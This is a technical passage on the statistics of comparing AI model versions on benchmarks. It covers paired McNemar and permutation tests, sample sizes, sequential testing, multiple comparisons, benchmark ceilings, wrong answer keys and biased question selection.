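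Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a one-billion-parameter model's score on the ARC Challenge benchmark varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. They also trained twenty models of that size, changing only the random starting weights in ten and only the order of the training data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also tended to vary more between the final checkpoints of a single run ($R^2$ of 0.82 and 0.86). A developer can therefore estimate a benchmark's training noise fairly well from the final checkpoints of one run.

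Wang shows that pairing and averaging can make differences easier to detect in such data. Developers started two training runs from the same checkpoint and tested both on SWE-bench Verified during training. Run B scored higher than run A throughout. To test how much this depended on the choice of tasks, Wang used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. In the unpaired version, run A often came out ahead. Using the same redrawn tasks for both runs gave a $z$ of 1.7, and averaging each task's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

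The formula for averaging predicts almost the same improvement. In these runs, the standard error from question sampling was about a sixth of the standard error from answer sampling, so averaging five answers per question should cut the total standard error by a factor of about 2.1. That would raise a $z$ of 1.7 to about 3.6.

When developers compare two training runs by plotting scores against training steps, as they often do, a clear gap between the curves can mislead them because every point on both curves comes from the same questions. Suppose two versions answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If further training changed nothing, the curves would be flat lines two points apart. But with a fresh set of 100 questions, each score would typically move by about 5 points, and the order could easily reverse. A gap that lasts through many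 checkpoints is good evidence of a difference that extends beyond those questions only if question-sampling noise is small, as it was in Wang's two runs.

Averaging scores over checkpoints estimates how well a run performed over a stretch of training, which suits a team choosing between two training methods. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging the final checkpoints' scores at both sizes raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. A developer about to release one checkpoint needs to know how good that checkpoint is, and should instead average repeated answers from it. If scores are rising quickly, an average that includes earlier checkpoints will be too low.

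Another approach is to average the checkpoints' weights and test the merged model. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the random variation in the checkpoints' weights is independent, merging $N$ checkpoints divides its variance by $N$. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so the real reduction may well be smaller. Merging also changes the model's ability. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), merged checkpoints scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary ones on an average of 12 benchmarks during the main phase of training, though the gap had largely closed by the end. If only the new checkpoint is merged, the comparison would count that gain as progress in training.

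### Sharing the random draws

Developers can also reduce answer-sampling noise without collecting more answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which both models use the same random numbers. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two versions that assign the same probabilities therefore pick the same token, so two identical copies would give identical answers and produce no flips.

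Each version still gives every answer as often as it would on its own, so the expected difference in scores does not change. But luck now affects both versions together, which introduces a covariance into the answer-sampling part:

$$V_a^{\text{coupled}} = V_a - 2\,E_x[\text{Cov}(A,B \mid x)]$$

In the running example, if shared draws made the random variation in the two versions' answers correlate at 0.5, $V_a$ would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Without shared draws, the developer would need twice as many answers to get the same reduction.

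Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with one and three billion parameters on computer science questions and needed 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was close to zero for very different ones. The method therefore suits successive versions and neighbouring checkpoints best. In its basic form, it requires both versions to use the same set of tokens and the tester to control the sampler. A developer can arrange that for its own models, but outsiders usually cannot, because most commercial services do not let users fix the random numbers reliably.

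The developer should share random numbers between versions but not between questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test that used the same seed, the number that determines all the random draws, for every question, which pushed the answers in each run towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between runs almost 12 times as much as they would have by chance. The number of right answers did not vary more than expected, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On a test whose right answers favour one letter, the gains and losses might not cancel out. Using a separate seed for each question avoids the problem.

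In a long answer, shared random numbers may help less after the first token that differs, because the two versions are then continuing different texts. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) works with whole answers instead. Its method draws an answer from the old version and reuses it for the new one with a probability that depends on how likely each version was to write it. If the answer is not reused, the method draws a replacement in a way that keeps the new version's overall distribution correct. Identical answers cancel out when one version's scores are subtracted from the other's, so they don't need to be scored. On checkpoints from three training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the cost of generating and scoring answers by 46% to 51% at about the same precision. That precision again accounts only for randomness in the answers to a fixed set of prompts.

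Using the same random draws for both models can change the result when a judge picks the better of two answers. If the shared draws lead both models to the same answer, the result is a tie, whereas independent sampling might have given either model a win. In one test by Corvelo Benz and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the models sampled independently, but ranked first alone when they shared draws.

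### Averages and repeated attempts

The average over many answers estimates the chance of success on one try, which can be the wrong measure for a user who can try again. Wang gives an example in which one model has a 10% chance of solving each question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if the user can check answers and keep trying, the first will eventually solve every question and the second only half. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often check whether an attempt worked, so a developer testing for dangerous abilities should also record how often a version succeeds at least once in several tries. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview with the second set of tools had an average success rate of 34.4%. The rate was 52.9% for at least one success in five tries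 and 15.5% for success on all five.

An average can also exaggerate a gain that users could already have had by sampling the old version repeatedly. If the old version answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and the new one 90%, a user who takes the majority of many answers would get almost every question right with either version.

With enough repeats, even a trivial improvement becomes statistically significant. Suppose the old version has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the new one has a 61% chance. The gain is the same on every question, so $V_q$ is zero, and the developer can make the standard error as small as it likes by sampling more answers. This would show that the new version is better on such questions, but a one-point gain may be far too small to justify a new safety assessment.

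## Statistical tests for paired results and the number of questions they need

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, calculates how often two equally able versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 gains and 30 losses. If neither version is better, a question that flips between right and wrong is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the test treats the 80 flips as 80 tosses of a fair coin.

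The chance of exactly 50 heads in 80 tosses is about 0.7%. More uneven results would be even more surprising, so the test adds the chances of 51, 52 and so on up to 80 heads, which brings the total to 1.65%. A split of 30 gains and 50 losses would have been just as surprising in the other direction, so the two-sided test doubles the total:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=50}^{80}\binom{80}{k}\frac{1}{2^{80}} \approx 0.033$$

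This p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally able. The gain is only just significant at the 0.05 level, since $p$ would have been 0.057 if one of the 50 gains had been a loss.

The z-score of 2.2 from the earlier calculation corresponds to a $p$ of 0.025. This is smaller than the exact value because the normal approximation uses a smooth curve for the number of gains, which must be a whole number. A gain from 60% to 64% is significant with up to 37 losses under the exact test and up to 42 under the approximation. In simulations with 500 questions, Kotawala found that both methods kept false alarms close to 5%, but the exact test detected 76% of real differences and the approximation 79%. The choice of test can change whether a result is significant. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, the flips between two open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B,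 split 295 to 249, which gives a $p$ of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. A developer should therefore choose the test before seeing the results.

A developer who only wants to know whether the new version is better can use a one-sided test, which counts only the upper tail and gives a $p$ of 0.0165 here. This makes gains easier to detect. But picking the direction after seeing which way the flips went raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 10%.

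### How many questions a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true one, so for it to clear that bar in 80% of draws, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. With a flip rate of $F$, the standard error is about $\sqrt{F/N}$, and the number of questions needed to detect a difference $D$ is

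$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,F}{D^2} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,F}{D^2}$$

To detect a 4-point gain with a 16% flip rate, a paired comparison needs about 785 questions. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,300 for each version.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest detectable difference for a benchmark of a given size:

$$D_{\min} = 2.80\,\sqrt{F/N}$$

With the 500 questions of the running example, the minimum detectable gain is 5.0 points. The benchmark would detect a true 4-point gain only about 60% of the time. With 80 flips, the exact test requires a net gain of at least 20 questions, or 4 points, so a smaller true gain reaches significance only when chance inflates the measured gain. If the true gain were 2 points, every significant gain measured with that many flips would be at least twice the true one.

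The smallest detectable difference depends on both the number of questions and which two versions are compared. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which tests add-ons to video question-answering systems, describes a 3-point effect as more informative than a 3.5-point effect on the same number of questions, because the 3-point comparison had far fewer flips.

The developer doesn't know the flip rate before running the test, but can estimate it from earlier updates. The counts in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* show how much the rate varies between benchmarks for a single update (Qwen2.5 to Qwen3). The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded accuracies and the study dropped answers that exceeded the length limit.

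| Benchmark | Questions | Gain (points) | Flips | Flip rate | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 3.1 | 103 | 8% | 2.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 7.5 | 735 | 15% | 1.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 500 | 2.8 | 94 | 19% | 5.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 1.2 | 32 | 20% | 9.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 3,000 | 2.1 | 793 | 26% | 2.6 |
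| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 4.5 | 142 | 32% | 7.5 |

The 3.1-point gain on GSM8K is clearly significant ($z$ of about 4). The larger gain on GPQA is not significant ($z$ of 1.7), because GPQA has fewer questions and a much higher flip rate. Neither coding test could reliably have detected a gain of 5 points.

The formula works well in practice. Kotawala calculated the required number of questions for three pairs of real models and drew 1,000 samples of that size for each pair. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. In 40 comparisons of open models, the benchmarks had too few questions to reliably detect any of the seven gaps of up to 2 points, but enough for every gap above 5 points. Kotawala also warns against adjusting for pairing by multiplying the number from a popular sample-size calculator by $1-r$. Several of these calculators give the number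 of questions per model for an unpaired test, so the result is only half of what is needed. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

If the developer averages $K$ answers per question from each version, the variance $V_q + V_a/K$ replaces $F$ in the formula. With the variances assumed for the running example, averaging ten answers would cut the number of questions needed from 785 to about 245.

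The 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions that suit a researcher who wants to avoid claiming a nonexistent improvement. A developer deciding whether to order a new safety assessment may worry more about missing a real gain. With 618 questions, a one-sided test of the running example can have a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% chance of missing a 4-point gain. By lowering the threshold for an alarm, the developer can swap these rates, accepting a 20% false-alarm rate for a 5% chance of missing the gain, without adding questions.

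### Partial credit and averaged answers

McNemar's test needs a right-or-wrong mark for each question. When tasks earn partial credit, or the developer averages the scores of ten answers to each question, the versions may differ by 0.3 on one question and 0.9 on another. Counting only which version did better on each question would discard the size of these differences.

With several hundred questions, a paired t-test is enough. It compares the paired $z$ with a distribution slightly wider than the normal one, because the variance is estimated from the data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses McNemar's test for right-or-wrong marks and paired t-tests for continuous scores on each sentence.

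The paired bootstrap redraws the questions many times, as Wang did with the two training runs, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting differences as its interval. It is convenient when the score is not a simple average and has no easy formula for its standard error, as long as the test has many questions.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong. If the versions are equally able, it should not matter which mark came from which version. The test randomly swaps the two marks on each question, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this $m$ times. If $b$ of the reshuffled differences are at least as large as the real one, then

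$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

For right-or-wrong marks, this test gives almost the same result as the exact McNemar test. When questions come in groups, the developer can swap the two versions' marks for a whole group at once.

Kübler and colleagues show how much partial credit can matter. They tested a heavily compressed Llama model on TruthfulQA, scoring each answer by its overlap with reference answers. The average score fell from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave a $p$ of 0.00001, but converting each score to pass or fail raised $p$ to 0.042.

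Averaging the marks for each question before applying the test avoids counting repeated answers as extra questions. Suppose the running example were repeated ten times and each version gave the same answers every time. Treating the runs as separate questions would turn 50 gains and 30 losses into 500 and 300, and raise $z$ from 2.2 to 7.1, though the developer would have learned nothing new.

### Detecting small losses in compressed models

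Kübler and colleagues developed their tests to detect damage from compression, so they used a one-sided McNemar test for losses. They describe a comparison by its flip rate and the share of flips that are losses. The model has become worse if and only if the true share of losses is above one half. The flip rate alone is not evidence of damage, because running the same model again, or on different hardware, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers.

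They used six benchmarks, with 25,282 questions in total, and combined the results in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the gains and losses from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. It works best when the damage is spread evenly.
- The largest-drop test takes the benchmark with the biggest fall relative to its standard error, and uses simulated coin tosses to find how often the biggest of six falls would be that large by chance. It works best when only one benchmark is affected.
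- Fisher's method, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines the p-values $p_i$ from $T$ benchmarks into $-2\sum \ln p_i$, which follows a known distribution (chi-squared with $2T$ degrees of freedom) if nothing has changed. In simulations its power fell between those of the other two.

The table gives six of their comparisons, which use Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The larger model was tested on only five of the benchmarks, with 20,282 questions.

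| Change to the model | Losses | Gains | Score change (points) | Pooled $p$ | Largest-drop $p$ | Fisher $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again unchanged | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8B, weights and calculations in 8-bit floating point | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 8B, weights only in 8 bits | 577 | 549 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| 8B, attention in 8 bits | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
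| 70B, attention in 8 bits | 453 | 395 | −0.29 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| 70B, weights and calculations in 8-bit integers | 485 | 362 | −0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |

The second and fourth rows have similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the fourth shows damage. In the third row, the pooled test detects no damage, while the other two methods indicate damage on GPQA, where the compressed model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4.

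Kübler and colleagues conclude from the fifth row that their method can detect losses of 0.3%, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The $p$ of 0.025 is one-sided and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test, and Fisher's method does not reach significance. They also tested more than a dozen compressed models and flagged any that failed at least one of the three tests. That rule could raise the false-alarm rate for a single model to as much as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. Of the net loss of 58 answers, 56 came from MMLU-Pro. The evidence for the losses of 0.6 and 0.8 points is much stronger.

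### From losses to gains

A developer looking for gains instead of drops can swap the two columns and use the same tests. The three ways of combining benchmarks also carry over, and a largest-gain test, the counterpart of the largest-drop test, seems especially useful for safety. A new version may improve greatly at one dangerous task and hardly at all at others, and a pooled test could miss that gain among thousands of flips from general-knowledge questions.

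Comparisons between model versions need more questions to reach the same precision because their flip rates are higher. Most of the compressed models had flip rates between 3% and 13%, compared with 17% to 29% on MMLU-Pro for the five version updates discussed earlier. At the 4.2% flip rate of the compressed 70-billion-parameter model, a one-sided test needs about 29,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point change. At the flip rates of the version updates, it needs between 120,000 and 200,000.

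Compression is supposed to leave a model's answers unchanged, so any reliable loss is a sign that something went wrong. Developers train a new version to behave differently, so a significant difference may only confirm that it does. They can safely drop questions that the old version always fails when looking for losses, but they have to keep those questions when looking for gains.

### Small test sets

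If all the flips are gains, the two-sided $p$ is $2 \times (1/2)^m$ for $m$ flips. That is 0.0625 for five flips and 0.031 for six, so a two-sided test needs at least six flips to reach significance at the 5% level, and a one-sided test needs at least five. On a 60-question benchmark, six gains with no losses is a 10-percentage-point improvement.

This limit affected an experiment in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026). The experiment tested methods that check a model's answers and replace doubtful ones, but the model had made only four errors on the set of mathematics problems. Even a method that corrected all four without making any correct answers wrong could not have produced a significant result.

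A test can have enough flips to reach significance and still be unlikely to reach it. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for unfair treatment, gives the power of the exact test for different numbers of flips. With six flips, the true chance that a flip goes in the favoured direction has to be 96% for the test to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The required figure falls to 84% with 15 flips and 80% with 20. In the running example, 62.5% of the flips were gains. If that were the true share, an 80% chance of significance would require about 126 flips. When there are few flips, each one also has a large effect on the result. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which includes a test of 52 diagnostic cases, cautions that a significant comparison may rest on only a handful of those cases.

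The normal approximation can be badly wrong on a test this small. Suppose the new version gains four questions out of 30 and loses none. The paired formula gives a difference of 13.3 points with a standard error of 6.2, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 26 points and excludes zero. But if each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so the exact $p$ is 0.125. The bootstrap interval also excludes zero, because only 1.4% of the resampled tests would contain none of the four gains. If there had been no flips at all, both methods would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 30 questions had proved the versions equal.

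Bowyer and colleagues measured how often such intervals fail by simulating pairs of models with known abilities and usually positive correlations, on tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. On the small tests, both the normal and the bootstrap intervals contained the true difference far less often than they should have. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the standard Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and does not shrink to zero width when a model gets every answer right.

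One recommended method for paired comparisons is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a set of assumptions under which any ability from 0 to 100% is equally likely for either model and their results probably correlate. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two abilities and a correlation from the prior, and weights each by how well it predicts the observed counts of gains, losses and agreements. The middle 95% of the weighted differences in ability form a 95% interval for the true difference. The same draws give the probability that the new version is better, which a p-value does not.

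These simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true abilities from the same distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried cases where that assumption was wrong, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. The exact McNemar test needs no prior and keeps false alarms below 5% for any number of questions, as long as the questions are independent. It does not estimate the size of the gain, so a developer with few questions has reason to report both the McNemar result and a Bayesian interval.

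### Several versions and several benchmarks

Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally able models answering the same 400 questions. Comparing every pair takes six tests, and at least one was significant in 19% of the simulations. Six independent tests would have produced at least one false alarm 26% of the time, but tests that share a model tend to produce false alarms in the same simulations.

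The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, and it brought the false-alarm rate down to 4%. Holm's correction, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It guarantees the same limit on the overall false-alarm rate and finds at least as many real differences.

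Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether any of the models differ. A repeated-measures analysis of variance does this by comparing the spread of the models' average scores with the variation left over after removing each question's difficulty. The Friedman test makes a similar comparison using ranks and is a useful check when answers are marked only right or wrong. If the overall test is significant, corrected pairwise tests can show which models differ.

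In a comparison of six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The overall test gave a $p$ of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a version that ignored which question each score came from.

To decide whether a new version needs a fresh assessment, a developer only has to compare it with the last fully assessed version, which avoids most of these comparisons. Testing on multiple benchmarks is harder to avoid. If the running example were one of five benchmarks, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.01 and a $p$ of 0.033 would not be significant. Restoring 80% power would take about 1,170 questions per benchmark instead of 785. According to Kotawala, 40 tests require 2.11 times as many questions per test as a single test.

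Without those extra questions, the correction makes real gains easier to miss. A developer that is more worried about missing a gain than about a false alarm might accept more false alarms, provided it decides how many in advance.

### Testing every checkpoint

Developers may also test repeatedly over time, for example by adding questions to the same comparison in batches and checking the result after each batch. If a developer does this ten times with equal batches and stops at the first $p$ below 0.05, two equally able versions will produce a false alarm about 19% of the time. *Who Drifted* (2026) criticises a more extreme form in the monitoring of AI products, where companies rerun a 5% test each time a new result arrives, with no guaranteed limit on the rate of false alarms.

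Sequential tests allow a developer to look as often as it likes. Kotawala's version works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the direction of each flip. After $G$ gains and $L$ losses, a gambler who believes that a share $\theta$ of flips are gains would have

$$\frac{\theta^{G}(1-\theta)^{L}}{(1/2)^{G+L}}$$

The test averages this amount over many values of $\theta$. If the versions are equally able, the bets are fair, and the chance that the average ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. The developer can therefore stop testing and declare a difference as soon as the average reaches 20 dollars.

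This freedom makes the test less sensitive. After the 50 gains and 30 losses of the running example, the gambler would have only about 1.70 dollars, too little to call the gain significant, though a test planned for exactly 500 questions does find it significant. In Kotawala's simulations, the sequential test needed on average about twice as many questions as a fixed test with 80% power. The sequential test can still need fewer questions when the true difference is much larger than the developer planned for, because it stops early.

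*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to a single model's score. It produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid no matter when the developer stops testing, and uses earlier results to choose which questions to ask next. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compares a new model with an old one on ten groups of questions at once while limiting the chance of even one false alarm across the groups.

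When a series of checkpoints is tested against the same old version, each checkpoint is a new model, so evidence about one does not simply add to evidence about the next. If ten checkpoints are all only as able as the old version, the chance of at least one false alarm could approach 40%. It would usually be lower, because all ten answer the same questions and are compared with the same answers from the old version.

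The developer can instead divide the permitted error among the tests. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) does this for benchmarks that grow over time, giving each version of the benchmark a share of the permitted error so that the shares add up to no more than the total. A developer planning to test five checkpoints could likewise allow each a 1% chance of a false alarm.

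Another option is to test every checkpoint at the usual 5% level and use new questions to retest any that show a significant difference. Reusing the original questions could reproduce a difference that arose by chance from the choice of questions. Two equally able versions would then show a significant difference in both tests only about once in 400 comparisons. But if each test has 80% power, a real gain would be significant in both only 64% of the time, so the second test should use considerably more questions than the first.

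## Ceilings, wrong answer keys and changed test conditions

The tests described so far account only for chance. They don't correct for a benchmark that has become too easy, or for a new version that was given more time than the old one. Pairing cancels any effect that adds the same amount to both versions' scores on a question, but an effect that is larger for one version stays in the difference, even with more questions of the same kind.

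### Ceilings and floors

Only flips, the items that one version passes and the other fails, show a change between versions. A benchmark reaches its ceiling when the old version passes every item, because no item can then flip from fail to pass.

Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions, has reached its ceiling. In April 2026 Anthropic ran 35 of the challenges on Claude Mythos Preview, ten times each, and the model succeeded every time. If Anthropic compares a later version with Mythos Preview on these challenges, results can only change from solved to failed. A model that is much better at hacking and one that is equally good would both score 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about frontier models. The perfect score also does not show that Mythos Preview can solve all challenges of this kind. A model that always failed a particular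 twelfth of them would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 35 in a random sample.

A benchmark can become unable to detect an improvement before any model scores 100%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview averaged 94.55%, so a successor could gain about 11 questions at most. If six of those have wrong answer keys, even a successor that answers every question correctly could not reach the six gains that a two-sided exact test needs for significance.

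Floors hide progress in the same way, since one version may be much closer to succeeding than another even when both fail every time. Partial credit can reveal some of that difference. Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser gives half a mark for a crash that the model controls and a full mark for running its own code, so a version can score before it completes an attack.

When models score near the top of a scale, a developer can switch to a measure with no upper limit. Anthropic stopped reporting AI research tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer separated recent models. It kept tasks such as speeding up the training of a language model, where the average speed-up rose from 17 times for Claude Opus 4.5 to 34 for Opus 4.6 and 52 for Mythos Preview. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how many tokens they use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information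 online, Mythos Preview scored only 3.2 points more than Opus 4.6 but used about a fifth as many tokens.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a share $e$ of all right-or-wrong marks is reversed, whichever version gave the answer. A version with a true success rate of $a$ then has an expected score of

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,(1-a) = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

The added $e$ is the same for both versions, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The factor $(1-2e)$ remains, so a true difference of $a-b$ appears as $(1-2e)(a-b)$. With 5% of marks reversed, a 4-point gain appears as 3.6 points.

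A wrong key that reverses both versions' marks on a question swaps gains and losses but leaves the number of flips unchanged. If 5% of the keys were wrong in this way, the 50 gains and 30 losses in the running example would become about 49 and 31. The $z$ would fall from 2.2 to 2.0, and the number of questions needed for 80% power would rise from 785 to about 970. The ceiling would also drop to 95%, the score a perfect version would get.

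Wrong keys often distort the difference less than this. If the answer is a formula or a number, a wrong key usually marks both versions wrong, even when their answers are correct. The question then adds nothing to the difference, which is multiplied by $1-e$ and falls to 3.8 points in the example.

Both calculations assume that the errors affect the two versions equally, but real errors often don't. One question in PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, offers three options for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance or speed. The official answer is 33 nanoseconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the question couldn't be answered, and the grader marked it wrong. A weaker version that guessed at random would have been marked right a third of the time.

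Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many such cases when physicists reviewed six benchmarks in their own subfields. They judged 86 of 202 questions to be flawed in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written academic questions. One answer key gave $-\sqrt{2}$, although its own algebra led to $2-\sqrt{2}$. They also examined 250 questions from four of the benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed, and attributed 143 of the failures to flawed questions or keys, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model.

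Grader errors had a large effect on PHYBench, which compares the form of an answer with that of the official one. It gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13 points below Claude Fable 5 with the original grader, but 2.6 points above it after the physicists removed flawed questions and switched to a grader that recognises equivalent answers. The 13-point deficit was mostly an artefact, and the final gap, about two questions out of 87, could easily be chance. These models come from rival companies, but the same thing could happen between two versions of one model if training changed how it writes formulas.

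Wrong keys can also favour a model that has learned them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to find labels that were probably wrong. One leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with those labels 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. A developer could run the same check on a new version, since real improvement should not make a model better at reproducing the key's mistakes.

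Wrong answer keys were a problem before language models existed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) showed that correcting the labels in two image-recognition benchmarks could change which model ranked higher if a large enough share of the test was mislabeled.

### Choosing which questions to keep

Kübler and colleagues ran the original model on MMLU-Pro ten times with a little randomness and dropped the questions it always passed or always failed, which cut the benchmark by almost half. The remaining questions contained 89% of the flips for one compressed copy of the model and 86% for another.

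The filter works for compressed copies because compression mostly changes answers the model was already unsure about, but a new version can change answers the old one was consistent about. Many of the shifts Cacioli found between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were so large that the old version must have either passed or failed the question on nearly every try, and the filter would drop many of those questions.

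Filtering in one direction is worse. Dropping only the questions that the old version always fails hides gains, while dropping only those it always passes hides losses and makes the new version look better. A safer way to save money is to keep every unstable question and a random quarter of the stable ones, counting each sampled stable question four times. The estimated difference is then correct on average, but its standard error must account for the weights.

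Keeping only the questions that the old version failed exaggerates the new version's gains, because some of those failures were bad luck. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. In the running example, the answer-sampling variance was 0.12. If half of that comes from the old version, it would fail on one try and pass on the next on about 6% of the questions, or 30 of the 500. An exact copy of the old version would therefore get about 30 of the 200 failed questions right. Compared with the old version's recorded score of zero on those questions, that looks like 30 gains and no losses, with a $z$ of 5.5. On the full benchmark, about 30 lucky passes would also turn into failures and cancel out those gains.

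The old version therefore needs fresh answers to the selected questions. It would get about 30 of the 200 right, while the new version got 50, so the gap would be 10 points instead of 25. Even that gap is larger than the 4 points on the whole benchmark, because the developer chose questions on which the old version is weak. Choosing questions this way would show a gap even between two equally able versions with different strengths. The developer can treat both versions evenly by keeping the questions that either one failed and then collecting fresh answers from both.

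Results from older benchmarks show that such a handicap can last. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions and excludes many candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the benchmark's other questions, which had not gone through that filter. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), removing the questions that one model could answer never improved the rank of another model built on the same pretrained model. A test made from the old version's failures could therefore underrate successors that share that version's pretraining and overrate one trained from scratch.

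Correcting a benchmark can introduce the same bias. On four of their benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so flawed questions stayed in if its answer happened to match the key. On a fifth, CMT-Benchmark, experts reviewed all 50 questions. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's lead in percentage points before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Over Fable 5, before | Over Fable 5, after | Over Gemini 3.1 Pro, before | Over Gemini 3.1 Pro, after |
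|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | −13.0 | 2.6 | −20.0 | 0.3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 5.5 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| UGPhysics | 4.8 | 4.3 | −3.5 | 1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 7.5 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 9.2 |

Correction moved the result in GPT-5.6-Sol's favour in seven of the eight comparisons on the first four benchmarks, and against it in both comparisons on CMT-Benchmark. Better grading explains part of this, and 50 questions are too few to be conclusive, but biased selection would produce the same pattern. Lucky failures are not the cause, because the scores come from separate runs.

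*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reduced the problem by rechecking every question that any of its models had failed. It acknowledges that badly written questions may remain where every model's answer matched the key.

### Prompts, tools and budgets

Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats these choices as sources of random error alongside the choice of questions. Asking more questions reduces only the error from the choice of questions. In a test on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, nominal 95% intervals based on a single judge model and prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000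 comparisons. That share fell as the number of comparisons grew.

Pairing removes part of this hidden error. If a harness helps both versions equally, its effect cancels. If it suits one version better, the effect remains. Let $\sigma_h$ be the typical size of this version-specific effect, and suppose the developer tests both versions under $H$ harnesses. Then

$$\text{Var}(D) \approx \frac{V_q + V_a/K}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_h^2}{H}$$

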